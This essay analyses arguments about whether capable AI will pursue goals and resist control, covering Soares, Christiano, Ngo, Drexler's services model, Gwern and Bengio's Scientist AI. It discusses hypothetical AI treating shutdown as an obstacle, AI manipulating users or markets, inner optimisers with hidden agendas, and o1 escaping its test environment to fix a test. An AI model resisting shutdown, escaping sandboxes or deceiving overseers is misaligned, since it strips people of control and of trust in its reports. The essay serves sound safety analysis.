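Soares adds that an AI's goal may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and admiration. Those wants served reproduction well enough until people invented contraception. Similarly, training might produce an AI that is excellent at overcoming obstacles to a goal that resembled the intended one only during training. Such an AI would treat its developers' attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

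The step from long tasks to persistence is convincing. Soares calls it almost a tautology, and it fits the way coding agents work. A later reviewer of the post pointed out that investors who complain that AI can't yet run a company are describing the same limitation as people who are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals. An AI that could run a company would remove that reason for relief.

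The step from persistence to resisting shutdown is much weaker. In the AI Alignment Forum discussion of the post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a system that is good at saying which action would produce the most X. When asked about Y instead, it might still favour X, or it might give good advice about Y. If it gives good advice about Y, people can change what it "wants" by typing something else. Christiano says that arguments for AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Concluding that a system will undermine safety measures because it wants something in Soares's sense confuses two meanings of "want".

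Soares responded to a related suggestion, to build an AI that only gives advice. He argued that if the task is complicated enough, the adviser has to see each new observation and recommend each new step, and people may not understand why it recommends them. The adviser is then directing the whole task, and calling it an adviser won't make it safe. That is a good reason to worry about the adviser, but it doesn't show what the adviser is aiming at. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion saw no important difference between asking a system for the best action once and asking it again whenever something changes.

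The same participant described a training method that might keep an AI's aims local. The AI works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates how well its latest work seems to serve the project. The AI might learn to do what looks good to the rater without learning to care how the project turns out. It could still finish the project, because the rater cares about the outcome and rates its work accordingly. The participant granted that such a system might perform worse than one trained directly on results, though training on six-month results would be very expensive.

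We often can't tell which sort of goal a system has from its success at a task. Suppose two coding agents have learned slightly different goals. One aims to do what the user currently asks, and the other aims to get the program working. Both will keep trying repairs and finish the job equally well. Their behavior differs only if the user cancels the job halfway through. The first agent then has no reason to continue, while the second has a reason to treat the cancellation as another obstacle. Even a thousand successful jobs would fit either goal if nobody cancelled any of them.

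Some of Soares's defenders accepted part of this. One said that wanting comes in degrees, that suitable prompts and scaffolds make a language model want things to a greater degree, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. He agreed that things would look fairly good if AI systems kept reasoning in ways that people could read and trust. The critics accepted that their argument would be less reassuring if agents came to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people. Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He argued that a system that gets high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it, whether or not its tasks are long.

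### Predictions due in December 2025

Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem about power-seeking, asked Soares for predictions that could show which of them was right, and offered some of his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, Turner was 85% confident that AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these imply about a 60% chance of both.

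A year after the deadline, no published test seems to match Turner's conditions. The closest evidence on full-length books comes from *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written books, in which people rated books averaging 49,000 words. The raters agreed very little, scoring 0.17 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. They were also rating AI-written books, not choosing between those and novels from a shop. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a similar project in several languages, two readers judged each book from five randomly chosen passages. That is a reasonable way to judge prose but not foreshadowing, which depends on passages that may be hundreds of pages apart.

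AI has done well with shorter fiction. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers often find AI-written texts easier to understand and more to their taste. About 900 people were asked to identify who had written various texts, and they were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another. But writing a good short story doesn't require the planning that made novels an interesting example.

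Using language models as judges wouldn't settle the matter either. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of stories on 11 aspects of creativity, without telling either group who had written them. The AI ratings differed significantly from the human ones on all 11 and strongly favoured stories written by AI.

So Turner's first prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted. The second is harder to assess, because nobody agreed on how to measure whether a system is "tool-like". One person replied to Turner that this was nearly the whole disagreement, and that science was far from being able to measure it. Turner suggested asking a panel of researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Another participant proposed defining a tool as a system, such as a calculator, that has no preferences about the world beyond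 its immediate task. On this definition, a tool can be part of a larger system that isn't a tool. Turner similarly expected most agency to come from scaffolds that tell a model to plan, criticise its plan, carry it out and review the result.

Even if AI had clearly succeeded at writing novels, that would have been limited evidence against Soares. It would have shown that he chose a bad example, because, as Christiano pointed out, an author can decide on the ending, make a note of it and add hints along the way. Soares's argument is about tasks in which outside events keep disrupting the plan, and writing a novel isn't one of them. A better test would use such a task and have somebody call it off before the end.

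### Degrees of agency and the size of goals

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, treats goal-directedness as a combination of six abilities that a system can have to different degrees. His list is more directly about power-seeking than Chai and Railton's seven capacities are.

| Ability | What it involves | How a capable system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A model of physics that represents everything except itself |
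| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that only ever plans which sub-question to take next |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by what they lead to | A system that follows rules whatever the results |
| Scale | Caring about effects that are far away or long delayed | An agent that ignores everything after the current job |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A group of AI systems that compete with one another |
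| Flexibility | Changing its plan when circumstances change | A system that can carry out plans made by others but can't revise them |

A calculator has none of these. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. The idealised agent in the risk arguments has all six. A system can therefore become more capable by improving in one row of the table, or in something outside it, without getting any closer to that agent.

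Ngo thinks that more intelligent systems will find it easier to acquire the abilities that make a system goal-directed, but that they won't acquire them unless training favours them. For example, the human visual system does very sophisticated work but has no goals of its own. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Understanding the world and wanting to change it seem inseparable to us because our ancestors needed both, but it may be easier to build a machine that does science than one that shares our desires.

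Some kinds of training do favour agency. An AI that learns in a complicated simulated world will usually do better if it thinks about the long-term effects of its actions, especially if it has to compete with others that do the same. Ngo also expects commercial pressure towards agency, because customers will pay more for a system that can work out for itself how to do a job. These are better reasons to expect goal-directed AI than the money pump or the length of the tasks, but they apply only to some developers and some kinds of training. They give no grounds for expecting AlphaFold's successors to start pursuing goals.

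An agent could also score highly on most of the list and still have only small-scale goals. Ngo treats the scale of an agent's goals as needing its own explanation, because nobody can train an AI on tasks that last for decades or involve the whole world. If an AI ends up with goals on that scale, they must have come from what it learned on smaller tasks.

Evolution never rewarded anyone for caring about the distant future, but some people now devote their lives to what will happen centuries from now. Ngo explains this by arguing that we form goals out of our concepts, which we can apply to new situations. An AI rewarded for collecting resources in a small simulation might learn the goal "get as many resources as possible", which has no natural limit outside the simulation. It might equally learn to "collect what this task needs", a goal limited by the task.

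Developers may prefer AIs with long-term goals, since an AI that runs a company has to work toward results years ahead. But the content of a goal matters as much as how far ahead it reaches. A highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain under human control might never try to gain influence, however far ahead it planned.

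## Could specialised AI services do the work without a general agent?

Even if greater capability alone doesn't give a system goals, people might build a general agent to do work that nothing else could. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks there is little such work. His 2019 report sets out the AI services model, or Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI consists of many systems that perform tasks, and agents are one optional kind.

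A service is a task, such as translating a page or labelling a photograph, that a system does for somebody within limits on time and resources. Services can contain other services. A self-driving car, for example, might combine separate services for detecting obstacles, planning a route and steering. Some services only coordinate others.

The model is "comprehensive" because one of its services is to develop new ones. If a hospital wants software that nobody has written, development services could interpret its request, ask about anything unclear, suggest a design, train and test a system, and monitor it in use. No single system would have to be good at everything, but the collection could eventually do any task that people can. It would match artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

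### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Many risk arguments involve an AI that rewrites itself until nobody can compete with it. Drexler agrees that AI could speed up AI research enormously, but denies that this requires a self-improving agent. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing benchmarks, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. Researchers can automate these tasks one at a time, and each success speeds up work on the rest. By 2017 they were already using learning algorithms to search for better neural networks. Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that Drexler had taken a similar position on nanotechnology, where he favoured precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

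Drexler argues that a single self-improving agent would be no simpler than a network of services, because it would need all the same abilities, and drawing a line around them doesn't make them simpler. Keeping the abilities in separate services also makes them easier to check. Developers can test a finished version before releasing it, ask several systems for competing proposals, and use others to find faults. Drexler expects systems with different training, information and roles to have trouble cooperating in a deception, especially if they keep no memory from one problem to the next.

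### Wide knowledge in a narrow job

Drexler argues that a system with superhuman knowledge of the world would not necessarily be dangerous, because the danger also depends on its job. His main example is translation. Translating a novel well requires understanding people's motives and cultural references, and translating a chemistry textbook requires knowing chemistry. A perfect translator might therefore know more about the world than any person does, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop.

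Google's translation software was already moving in this direction in 2016. Google trained it on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one version could translate both ways between 12 pairs of languages. Researchers found that this software internally represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. The training data, the measure of success and the limits on computing power were enough to specify the task without a formal definition of translation.

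Drexler also thinks that optimising a system for a task usually narrows what it can do. A car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers reward a translation system for quality and penalise it for computing time, any time it spends planning to acquire more computers will lower its score, so training will tend to remove such planning.

The case for specialised services is convincing for translating a sentence, where planning ahead doesn't help and developers can measure the cost of each output, but less so for a job that lasts months. Acquiring more computers might help with that job, so training that rewards success might strengthen the tendency to acquire them.

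### Using orthogonality against instrumental convergence

People usually use the orthogonality thesis to argue that intelligence won't make a system good. Drexler uses it to argue that intelligence won't make a system ambitious either. His argument is roughly this:

1. More or less any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal.
2. Finishing a bounded task is a possible goal.
3. So a system could apply superhuman intelligence to a bounded task.
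4. Seeking long-term survival or extra resources would waste effort on such a task.
5. So a system can be superhumanly intelligent and have no instrumental reason to seek power.

Bostrom could accept all of this, because he claimed only that instrumental convergence holds for a wide range of goals, and that his argument about survival applies to goals that concern the future. Drexler is criticising the common habit of applying the instrumental convergence thesis to every sufficiently intelligent system.

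A goal can have a narrow subject without being bounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saying around 1990 that a system with the goal of playing the best possible chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The task of choosing a move within ten seconds on one computer is bounded, because it includes limits on time and hardware.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can't show that training will produce a system with a bounded goal. Bostrom's side can't use it to show that training will produce a terrible goal either.

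The argument therefore depends mostly on Drexler's practical claim that useful work divides naturally into bounded tasks. He thinks even large projects divide this way, because consulting users, choosing systems, supplying resources and checking quality are all bounded too. But he doesn't think people will always set limits. He imagines someone giving a system access to the internet and training it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. The system could bet against a company's shares, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

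### Tendencies without a will

Drexler uses "tropism" for a tendency that a collection of AI services can have even though no service in it has the corresponding goal. Biologists use the term for responses such as a shoot bending towards light without planning to reach it. Drexler finds a tropism for each of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

| What Bostrom's agent would seek | How the same tendency arises among services |
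|---|---|
| Survival | Users keep software that is valuable and scrap software that isn't. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, though missiles don't |
| Unchanged goals | Security services protect other software from tampering, while still letting its owners upgrade it |
| Better reasoning | Some services do AI research, which makes later systems more intelligent |
| Better technology | Competition drives improvements in hardware and software |
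| Resources | Systems acquire resources by providing something of value, or by fraud or theft |

The world economy already shows all five tendencies, including accumulating resources and improving its technology, but nobody would infer that it has a will. Drexler thinks it would be just as mistaken to infer a "superintelligent will" from the same tendencies in a world full of AI services.

The distinction matters for anyone trying to stop such a system, because an agent with a will might foresee the attempt and prepare for it. A tropism involves no foresight, although the people who profit from a harmful service may defend it cleverly. Drexler still regards the accidental emergence of agents from interacting services as a real concern, because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors.

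### Creatures and resources

Drexler revised his case in January 2026, in *The Resource Frame*. He uses the term "creature frame" for the expectation that any really intelligent system will pursue its own goals, try to preserve itself and resist constraints. In the resource frame, AI is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

Drexler thinks the habit of picturing AI as a creature comes from our experience with animals, whose minds evolved because they helped the animals survive and reproduce. Developers instead adjust a network's parameters to make it better at its tasks, and they keep the designs and training methods that give useful results. Neither process rewards a system for its own survival. A fleet of robots can share what each has learned through software updates, so the knowledge is kept when individual robots are lost.

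He concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or role. He compares them to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often in ways that made them less able to survive in the wild.

Language models complicate this account because they learn from human writing, much of it by or about people who want to stay alive and gain power. Drexler accepts that a model can reproduce these patterns and act on them. But he calls the result contingent agency, because it depends on particular training, designs or circumstances, and he thinks it is easier to change than a drive around which a whole system is organised.

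A goal's origin doesn't obviously determine how hard the goal is to change. If training accidentally gives a system a lasting goal, the system could have as much reason to protect that goal as an animal has to protect its young. Showing that AI doesn't inherit animal drives is a good answer to someone who assumes it must, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, because his agent seeks survival only as a means to its goals and not from inherited instinct.

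Drexler seems to agree, since he says that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. He also says he isn't claiming that AI can't be goal-directed, that developing it carries no serious risks, or that capable AI is automatically safe. He claims that current methods don't produce basic survival drives by default, and that thinking of AI as a creature leads safety researchers to focus on the wrong problems. He worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways. He also claims that people can organise very capable AI so that it remains steerable and helps with safety research.

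Drexler's proposal copies the way large organisations work. Suppose a city wants a new tram line. Some AI systems would draw up alternative plans, and others would compare them. People would choose a plan or ask for changes. Other systems would then carry out particular jobs, each with limited authority and a limited budget, while others monitored the results. He thinks greater intelligence would be useful in every one of these roles. He says the arrangement would reduce risk but not eliminate it.

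### Who has to prove what?

Drexler argues that his opponents must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that capable AI can be built without it.

This correctly answers the universal claim, since one superhuman translator that only translated would refute it. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the agents people build are dangerous and do enough damage. The existence of a safe design doesn't refute this, because people could still build dangerous agents too.

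Suppose twenty developers could all use a safe design, but each has an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous agent instead. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. To be confident that none will, we would need to know something about all twenty. So Drexler, rather than Carlsmith, needs a claim about nearly every developer, at least if he wants to show that the danger won't arise.

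Carlsmith still has to support his premises, and a critic can reject them as poorly supported without proving that the future will be safe. A dangerous agent might also do little damage if the rest of the world can contain it. If safe services are as cheap and useful as a general agent, people have less reason to build the agent, and they may also be able to use the services to defend themselves against one.

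So whether a safe design can compete matters more than whether one exists. Drexler argued in 2019 that general, self-modifying agents would offer no compelling advantage over services. But he thought people would probably build such agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want to. He hoped that very capable services would come first and make the world better prepared.

### Would agents beat tools?

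An older proposal is that AI should only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Such a program calculates which action would do best by some measure. It is a tool if it shows the answer to a person, and an agent if it carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually choose to build the tool. Drexler's model also allows services that are agents with bounded tasks.

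The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win because they are worth more to their users. People would rather be driven to their destination than given directions. Waiting for a human also becomes a bigger source of delay as everything else speeds up. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. Chess followed a similar path. People who played with the help of computers at first chose most of the moves themselves, but human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided later games.

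Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, where a slow reaction can be disastrous. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice. Ngo doubts this will last, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on how another AI carries it out. The company may then combine these systems into one with an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

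Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can reach an answer with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so it can match a tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

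The proof shows that having more options can't hurt an ideal learner, but buyers also care about cost, reliability and safety. "Action" also covers very different things here. A translation program that attends more to one word than another is choosing how to compute, but we can't infer from this whether it wants to influence the world. Gwern's economic argument is stronger, but it shows only that people will want systems that act, and many of those systems could have bounded tasks.

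A tool that only makes plans can also lead its users to adopt agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the user's resources efficiently, and the AI itself is an unusually effective resource. The tool might therefore recommend letting it run the project. It can recommend this without wanting anything, and the user can refuse, but Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less carefully the more they trust it.

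If developers reward an AI adviser for what happens after it gives advice, it may learn to manipulate people into accepting the advice. Drexler suggests optimising instead for what would happen if people followed each suggestion, which doesn't reward persuasion. He concedes that competition might still favour perversely appealing advice.

### One large system or many small ones?

A general agent might also outcompete a collection of specialists by performing better. Ngo doubts that people can divide hard tasks neatly. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's model in mind and kept revising that impression. He can't see how one service could understand the idea while another wrote the essay.

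Ngo adds that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to combine those services in one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks quickly. He accepts that such a system could have modules, as a brain does, but nobody designed the brain's parts to do separate, known jobs. He expects systems that learn their own structure to outcompete systems whose parts people have to understand.

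Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. An overseer could choose and direct the services, but it would need to understand the world broadly and follow projects for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler would probably divide the overseer into bounded services too, which leads back to the disagreement about whether such divisions are efficient.

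Ngo expects services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he thinks unified agents will eventually overtake these services, and he doesn't trust global coordination to stop people from building such agents.

Rohin Shah, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), also expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power. He expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once people could build one. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had done better by training one network on a whole task than by designing a separate part for each step.

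Hanson compares this to an old mistake in economics. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one dominant firm, and many people found this plausible. But a firm usually gains by doing a job itself only if the job needs close coordination with its other work or is hard to put into a contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics similarly underestimate how much internal structure large systems need. A dangerous "lump" would be a set of tasks so broad that we should fear a system that did them all with the wrong values, and so closely connected that splitting them up would be very inefficient.

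The comparison with firms is a reason not to assume that everything will merge, but we can't infer from it how large AI systems will be. A growing firm has to hire more managers and persuade more people to cooperate. An AI company can run many copies of one model with the same knowledge and training, so some of the costs that limit firms may be much lower.

The argument changed once developers began training one large general model on a huge range of data and then adapting it to particular tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) illustrates the effect with invented figures. Suppose automating each task separately would cost $1 trillion, while a general model would cost $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating the first task would cost $1 trillion either way, but automating a hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion with the general model instead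 of $100 trillion. Automation could then spread across the economy much faster than if companies started again for every task.

This differs from the lumping Ngo feared, because the tasks share a model but not necessarily an agent. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that companies will shrink models for easy jobs such as translation, because smaller ones are cheaper to run, while a job like running a company may need a very general model. But systems built from the same model may share its faults, so they could provide much weaker checks on one another than Drexler hoped.

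### The services model in 2026

AI in 2026 is modular in some ways and general in others. Many products combine several models with databases and ordinary software. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes groups of agents in which some find or read documents and others use the results, so that the group can produce a financial analysis that no member could do alone. Standard protocols now let such agents exchange information and use one another's services, and make it easier to use cheap specialised agents instead of an expensive general model for everything.

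The paper describes this as a possible route to "patchwork AGI", a network that is generally intelligent even though none of its members is. Drexler sees such a network as a possible alternative to a dangerous agent. But if the network has abilities that nobody tested for in its members, showing that each member is safe doesn't show that the network is safe.

The models inside these systems are much more general than the specialists many readers took Drexler to be predicting. *Position* (2026) argues that coordinated agents are a better path to AGI than ever larger single models, but concedes that most research still focuses on single models and that nobody has proved coordinated agents better overall. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) recommends a society of specialists instead of pursuing AGI through scale. Both papers argue for a change of course, which suggests that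 specialisation is not yet the dominant approach.

Drexler sees this mixture of many models, often started only when somebody needs them, as support for the resource frame. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It argues that human experts, such as the chess champion Garry Kasparov, rely on a vast store of patterns from one field, so AGI may already be emerging as specialised abilities accumulate. The earlier *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* took a middle position, crediting Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one huge one, but not with foreseeing the general models from which they would descend.

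*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, argues instead that companies are building agents because customers want them, and that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

That example is awkward for the services model even though o1 was still working on its assigned task. Completing a test is a bounded goal, but the model reached it by means the testers hadn't planned for. Limiting what a system is supposed to achieve doesn't automatically limit how it does so. Drexler's services need both limits, and somebody has to enforce the limit on methods.

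The spread of agents is consistent with Drexler's model, because he always counted agents with bounded tasks as services. But this makes the model hard to test. Ngo complained in 2019 that "service" was vague and might not fit much more powerful AI, and coding agents illustrate the problem. An agent asked to fix a crash by this evening is providing a service. If its owner tells it to keep a company growing indefinitely, it is no longer providing a service, although nothing inside it has changed. "Service" therefore describes a role, and good behaviour in a bounded role may be poor evidence of how the same system would behave in an unlimited one.

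## Do the arguments apply to systems that only predict?

A coding agent acts on whatever job it gets, so it can move from a bounded job to an unlimited one. AlphaFold can't, because it returns a protein shape and stops, whatever its owner plans to do with the shape.

AlphaFold does not meet most of the conditions for instrumental convergence. Its training did not reward it for the effects of its predictions, and it shows no sign of a final goal that its survival could serve. It also has no model of the laboratory that uses it, its off switch or the people who could press it.

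A program that looks for tumours in medical scans is slightly harder to classify. Suppose its developers count every tumour twice in training, because missing one is worse than a false alarm. For a scan with a one-in-three chance of cancer, the program will then report one in two. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count this uneven weighting as a preference and say that evenly weighted training produces none. But instrumental convergence requires a system to favour some state of the world, and this program only favours an answer. It would report the same inflated figure even if doing so led the hospital to scrap it.

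Narrow systems also lack the general knowledge needed to escape human control, but this is a weaker safeguard than having no goals. Bengio and colleagues point out that narrow agents with complementary skills, such as hacking and persuasion, might collude. Predictors with no goals would have no reason to collude.

### A predictor that knows about everything

A predictor that could estimate the answer to almost any question better than people can would be able to forecast what companies, governments and other AI systems will do. To do that, it would have to understand plans, power and the reasons an agent might resist shutdown. It would probably have to know about itself too, because its forecasts would affect events. It would differ from the agent in the risk arguments only in not choosing its answers to serve a goal.

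Whether a system that only predicts has goals about the future depends on what "accuracy" means in its training. It might aim only to answer the present question accurately, or it might aim to give as many accurate answers as possible over the next century. The second aim is a final goal about the future, and staying switched on and having more computers would help the system achieve it. Bengio and colleagues add that such a system could improve its score by making the world easier to predict.

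Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Early work on oracles, including a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, was mostly about how to confine a superintelligence that already existed. Confinement is incomplete because the system still affects the world through its answers and might choose them for their effects. One later suggestion was to ask the oracle only about an imaginary world in which nobody reads its answer. More recently, researchers have proposed training a system so that it never develops a goal.

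### Scientist AI

The best-developed of these is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely a given answer is to be true.

The world model weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but a new drug has no chance of causing liver damage under the first and a 40% chance under the second. The answer should be 20%. Ordinary training might arbitrarily settle on the first theory and produce a confident answer of zero.

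Bengio and colleagues think that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is supposed to have plenty of intelligence but no goals, and to affect the world only by outputting a probability. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. People could use it to choose experiments, to check the actions of other AI systems, or to study whether a safe superintelligence is possible.

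*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact version of the design, which begins by relabelling the training data. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that if a company announces that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so on a certain date. The predictor must separately assign a probability to the claim that the product is safe. The relabelling matters because a system that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the writers' goals. In this design, those goals are only facts about the writers that help to explain what they wrote.

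In what Bengio and colleagues call "consequence-invariant" training, the data stays fixed throughout a training run, and developers must not reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences. For example, it can estimate how many people would stop flying if it announced a high risk of crashes, but training doesn't reward it for influencing whether they fly.

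Ordinary software outside the predictor handles any choice of action, and people can read its rules. A guardrail in this software uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the risk of a specified harm, and blocks the answer or action if the increase is too large.

Much of this design doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the relabelling but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, but the short-term plan from 2025 was to adapt one as a guardrail. The safety argument for the full design therefore doesn't cover the version that developers could build soonest.

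### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor with no goals can face a choice between answers that lead to different outcomes. Suppose a widely trusted AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, many depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 95%.

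A forecast of 5% is accurate, because publishing it makes the chance 5%. A forecast of 95% is accurate for the same reason. One common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected errors are:

- for a forecast of 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- for a forecast of 95%: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

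So a system that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank standing.

The harmful forecast can even be the more accurate one. If a low forecast instead left a 20% chance of a run, the best low forecast would be 20%, with an expected error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the expected error for the 95% forecast would still be 0.0475. If developers tried out several versions and kept whichever proved most accurate once its forecasts were published, they would tend to keep the one that causes bank runs, even if it had no goal of causing them and no concept of a bank.

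Consequence-invariant training rules out this way of choosing versions. The data for a later training run can include what happens after publication, but only as another record to explain. This rule is sensible but may be hard to follow for long, because a company whose forecasts keep coming true will probably want to build its next product the same way.

The rule still doesn't determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues have the outside software request an estimate of how likely a run would be if it published a particular number, then look for a number that matches the estimate. In the original example, both 5% and 95% match. When several numbers match, the software must choose by a rule that people have written down and checked, such as publishing the number with the lowest risk of harm, which here is 5%.

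The guardrail provides another check. Suppose the chance of a run is also 5% if the AI publishes nothing. Publishing 95% would then multiply the odds of a run by 361, from 19 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour. The guardrail would withhold that forecast unless its limit was extremely loose.

Sometimes no forecast would match the chance of a run once it was published. If a high forecast prompted the central bank to lend the bank money, the chance of a run might be 5% after a high forecast and 95% after a low one. The closest forecast is then 50%, which is wrong by 45 percentage points. In such cases the software can publish the closest number or withhold the forecast. It could also predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which would give a single answer, but that answer might be badly wrong once people read it.

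Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance more exactly, using symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only in their labels, training must treat them alike. They illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the number to 10 and remain accurate by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

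A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this. If it forecasts a 75% chance of going up from −3, it must also forecast a 75% chance of going down from 3, which leads away from 10. But it could steer the number back to zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A bank run and a calm day are not mirror images of each other, so the symmetry probably wouldn't determine which of the two forecasts, 5% or 95%, the predictor gives, and the written rule has to do that instead.

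This is a good answer to the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts, but it moves the choice to the outside software. That software selects outputs for their effects, so the system as a whole no longer only predicts. The advantage is that people can read the rule the software uses, which they can't do with a goal hidden in a neural network.

### Could training produce an agent by accident?

Training that rewards only accuracy might still produce a network with a goal. To predict how people plan, the network may have to contain a part that can plan. That part might then pursue a goal of its own, giving accurate answers most of the time and false ones when they would advance that goal. AI safety researchers call such a planner an inner optimiser.

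In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think that Scientist AI, their proposed system that only predicts, is unlikely to have a hidden agenda. First, a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, so it gets less weight in the world model. Second, a network with limited computing power would have to use some of it for scheming, which would make its predictions worse. The first reason is about the theories in the world model, so it doesn't directly show whether the network that handles them will contain a hidden agenda.

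The main theorem of the 2026 paper approaches the question differently. It begins with a harmful event that the designers choose, such as the AI escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as "dangerous" if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering any questions. The theorem then sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. At any step of training,

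P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Training multiplies the dangerous fraction of each band by at most C, so afterwards that fraction is at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it is also at most C × R.

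The inequality requires only that some finite C exists and that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. It is reassuring only if several further assumptions also hold.

| Assumption | What it means | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | R is tiny | One fault in a network causes many harmful errors at once |
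| Training doesn't favour them much | C is small enough that C × R is still tiny | Something that training rewards tends to accompany dangerous behaviour |
| The starting assumptions and data are neutral | Nobody has chosen them to steer events | Somebody tampers with the data |
| The ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Even perfect use of the evidence leaves an acceptable risk | The evidence doesn't reveal an important hazard |

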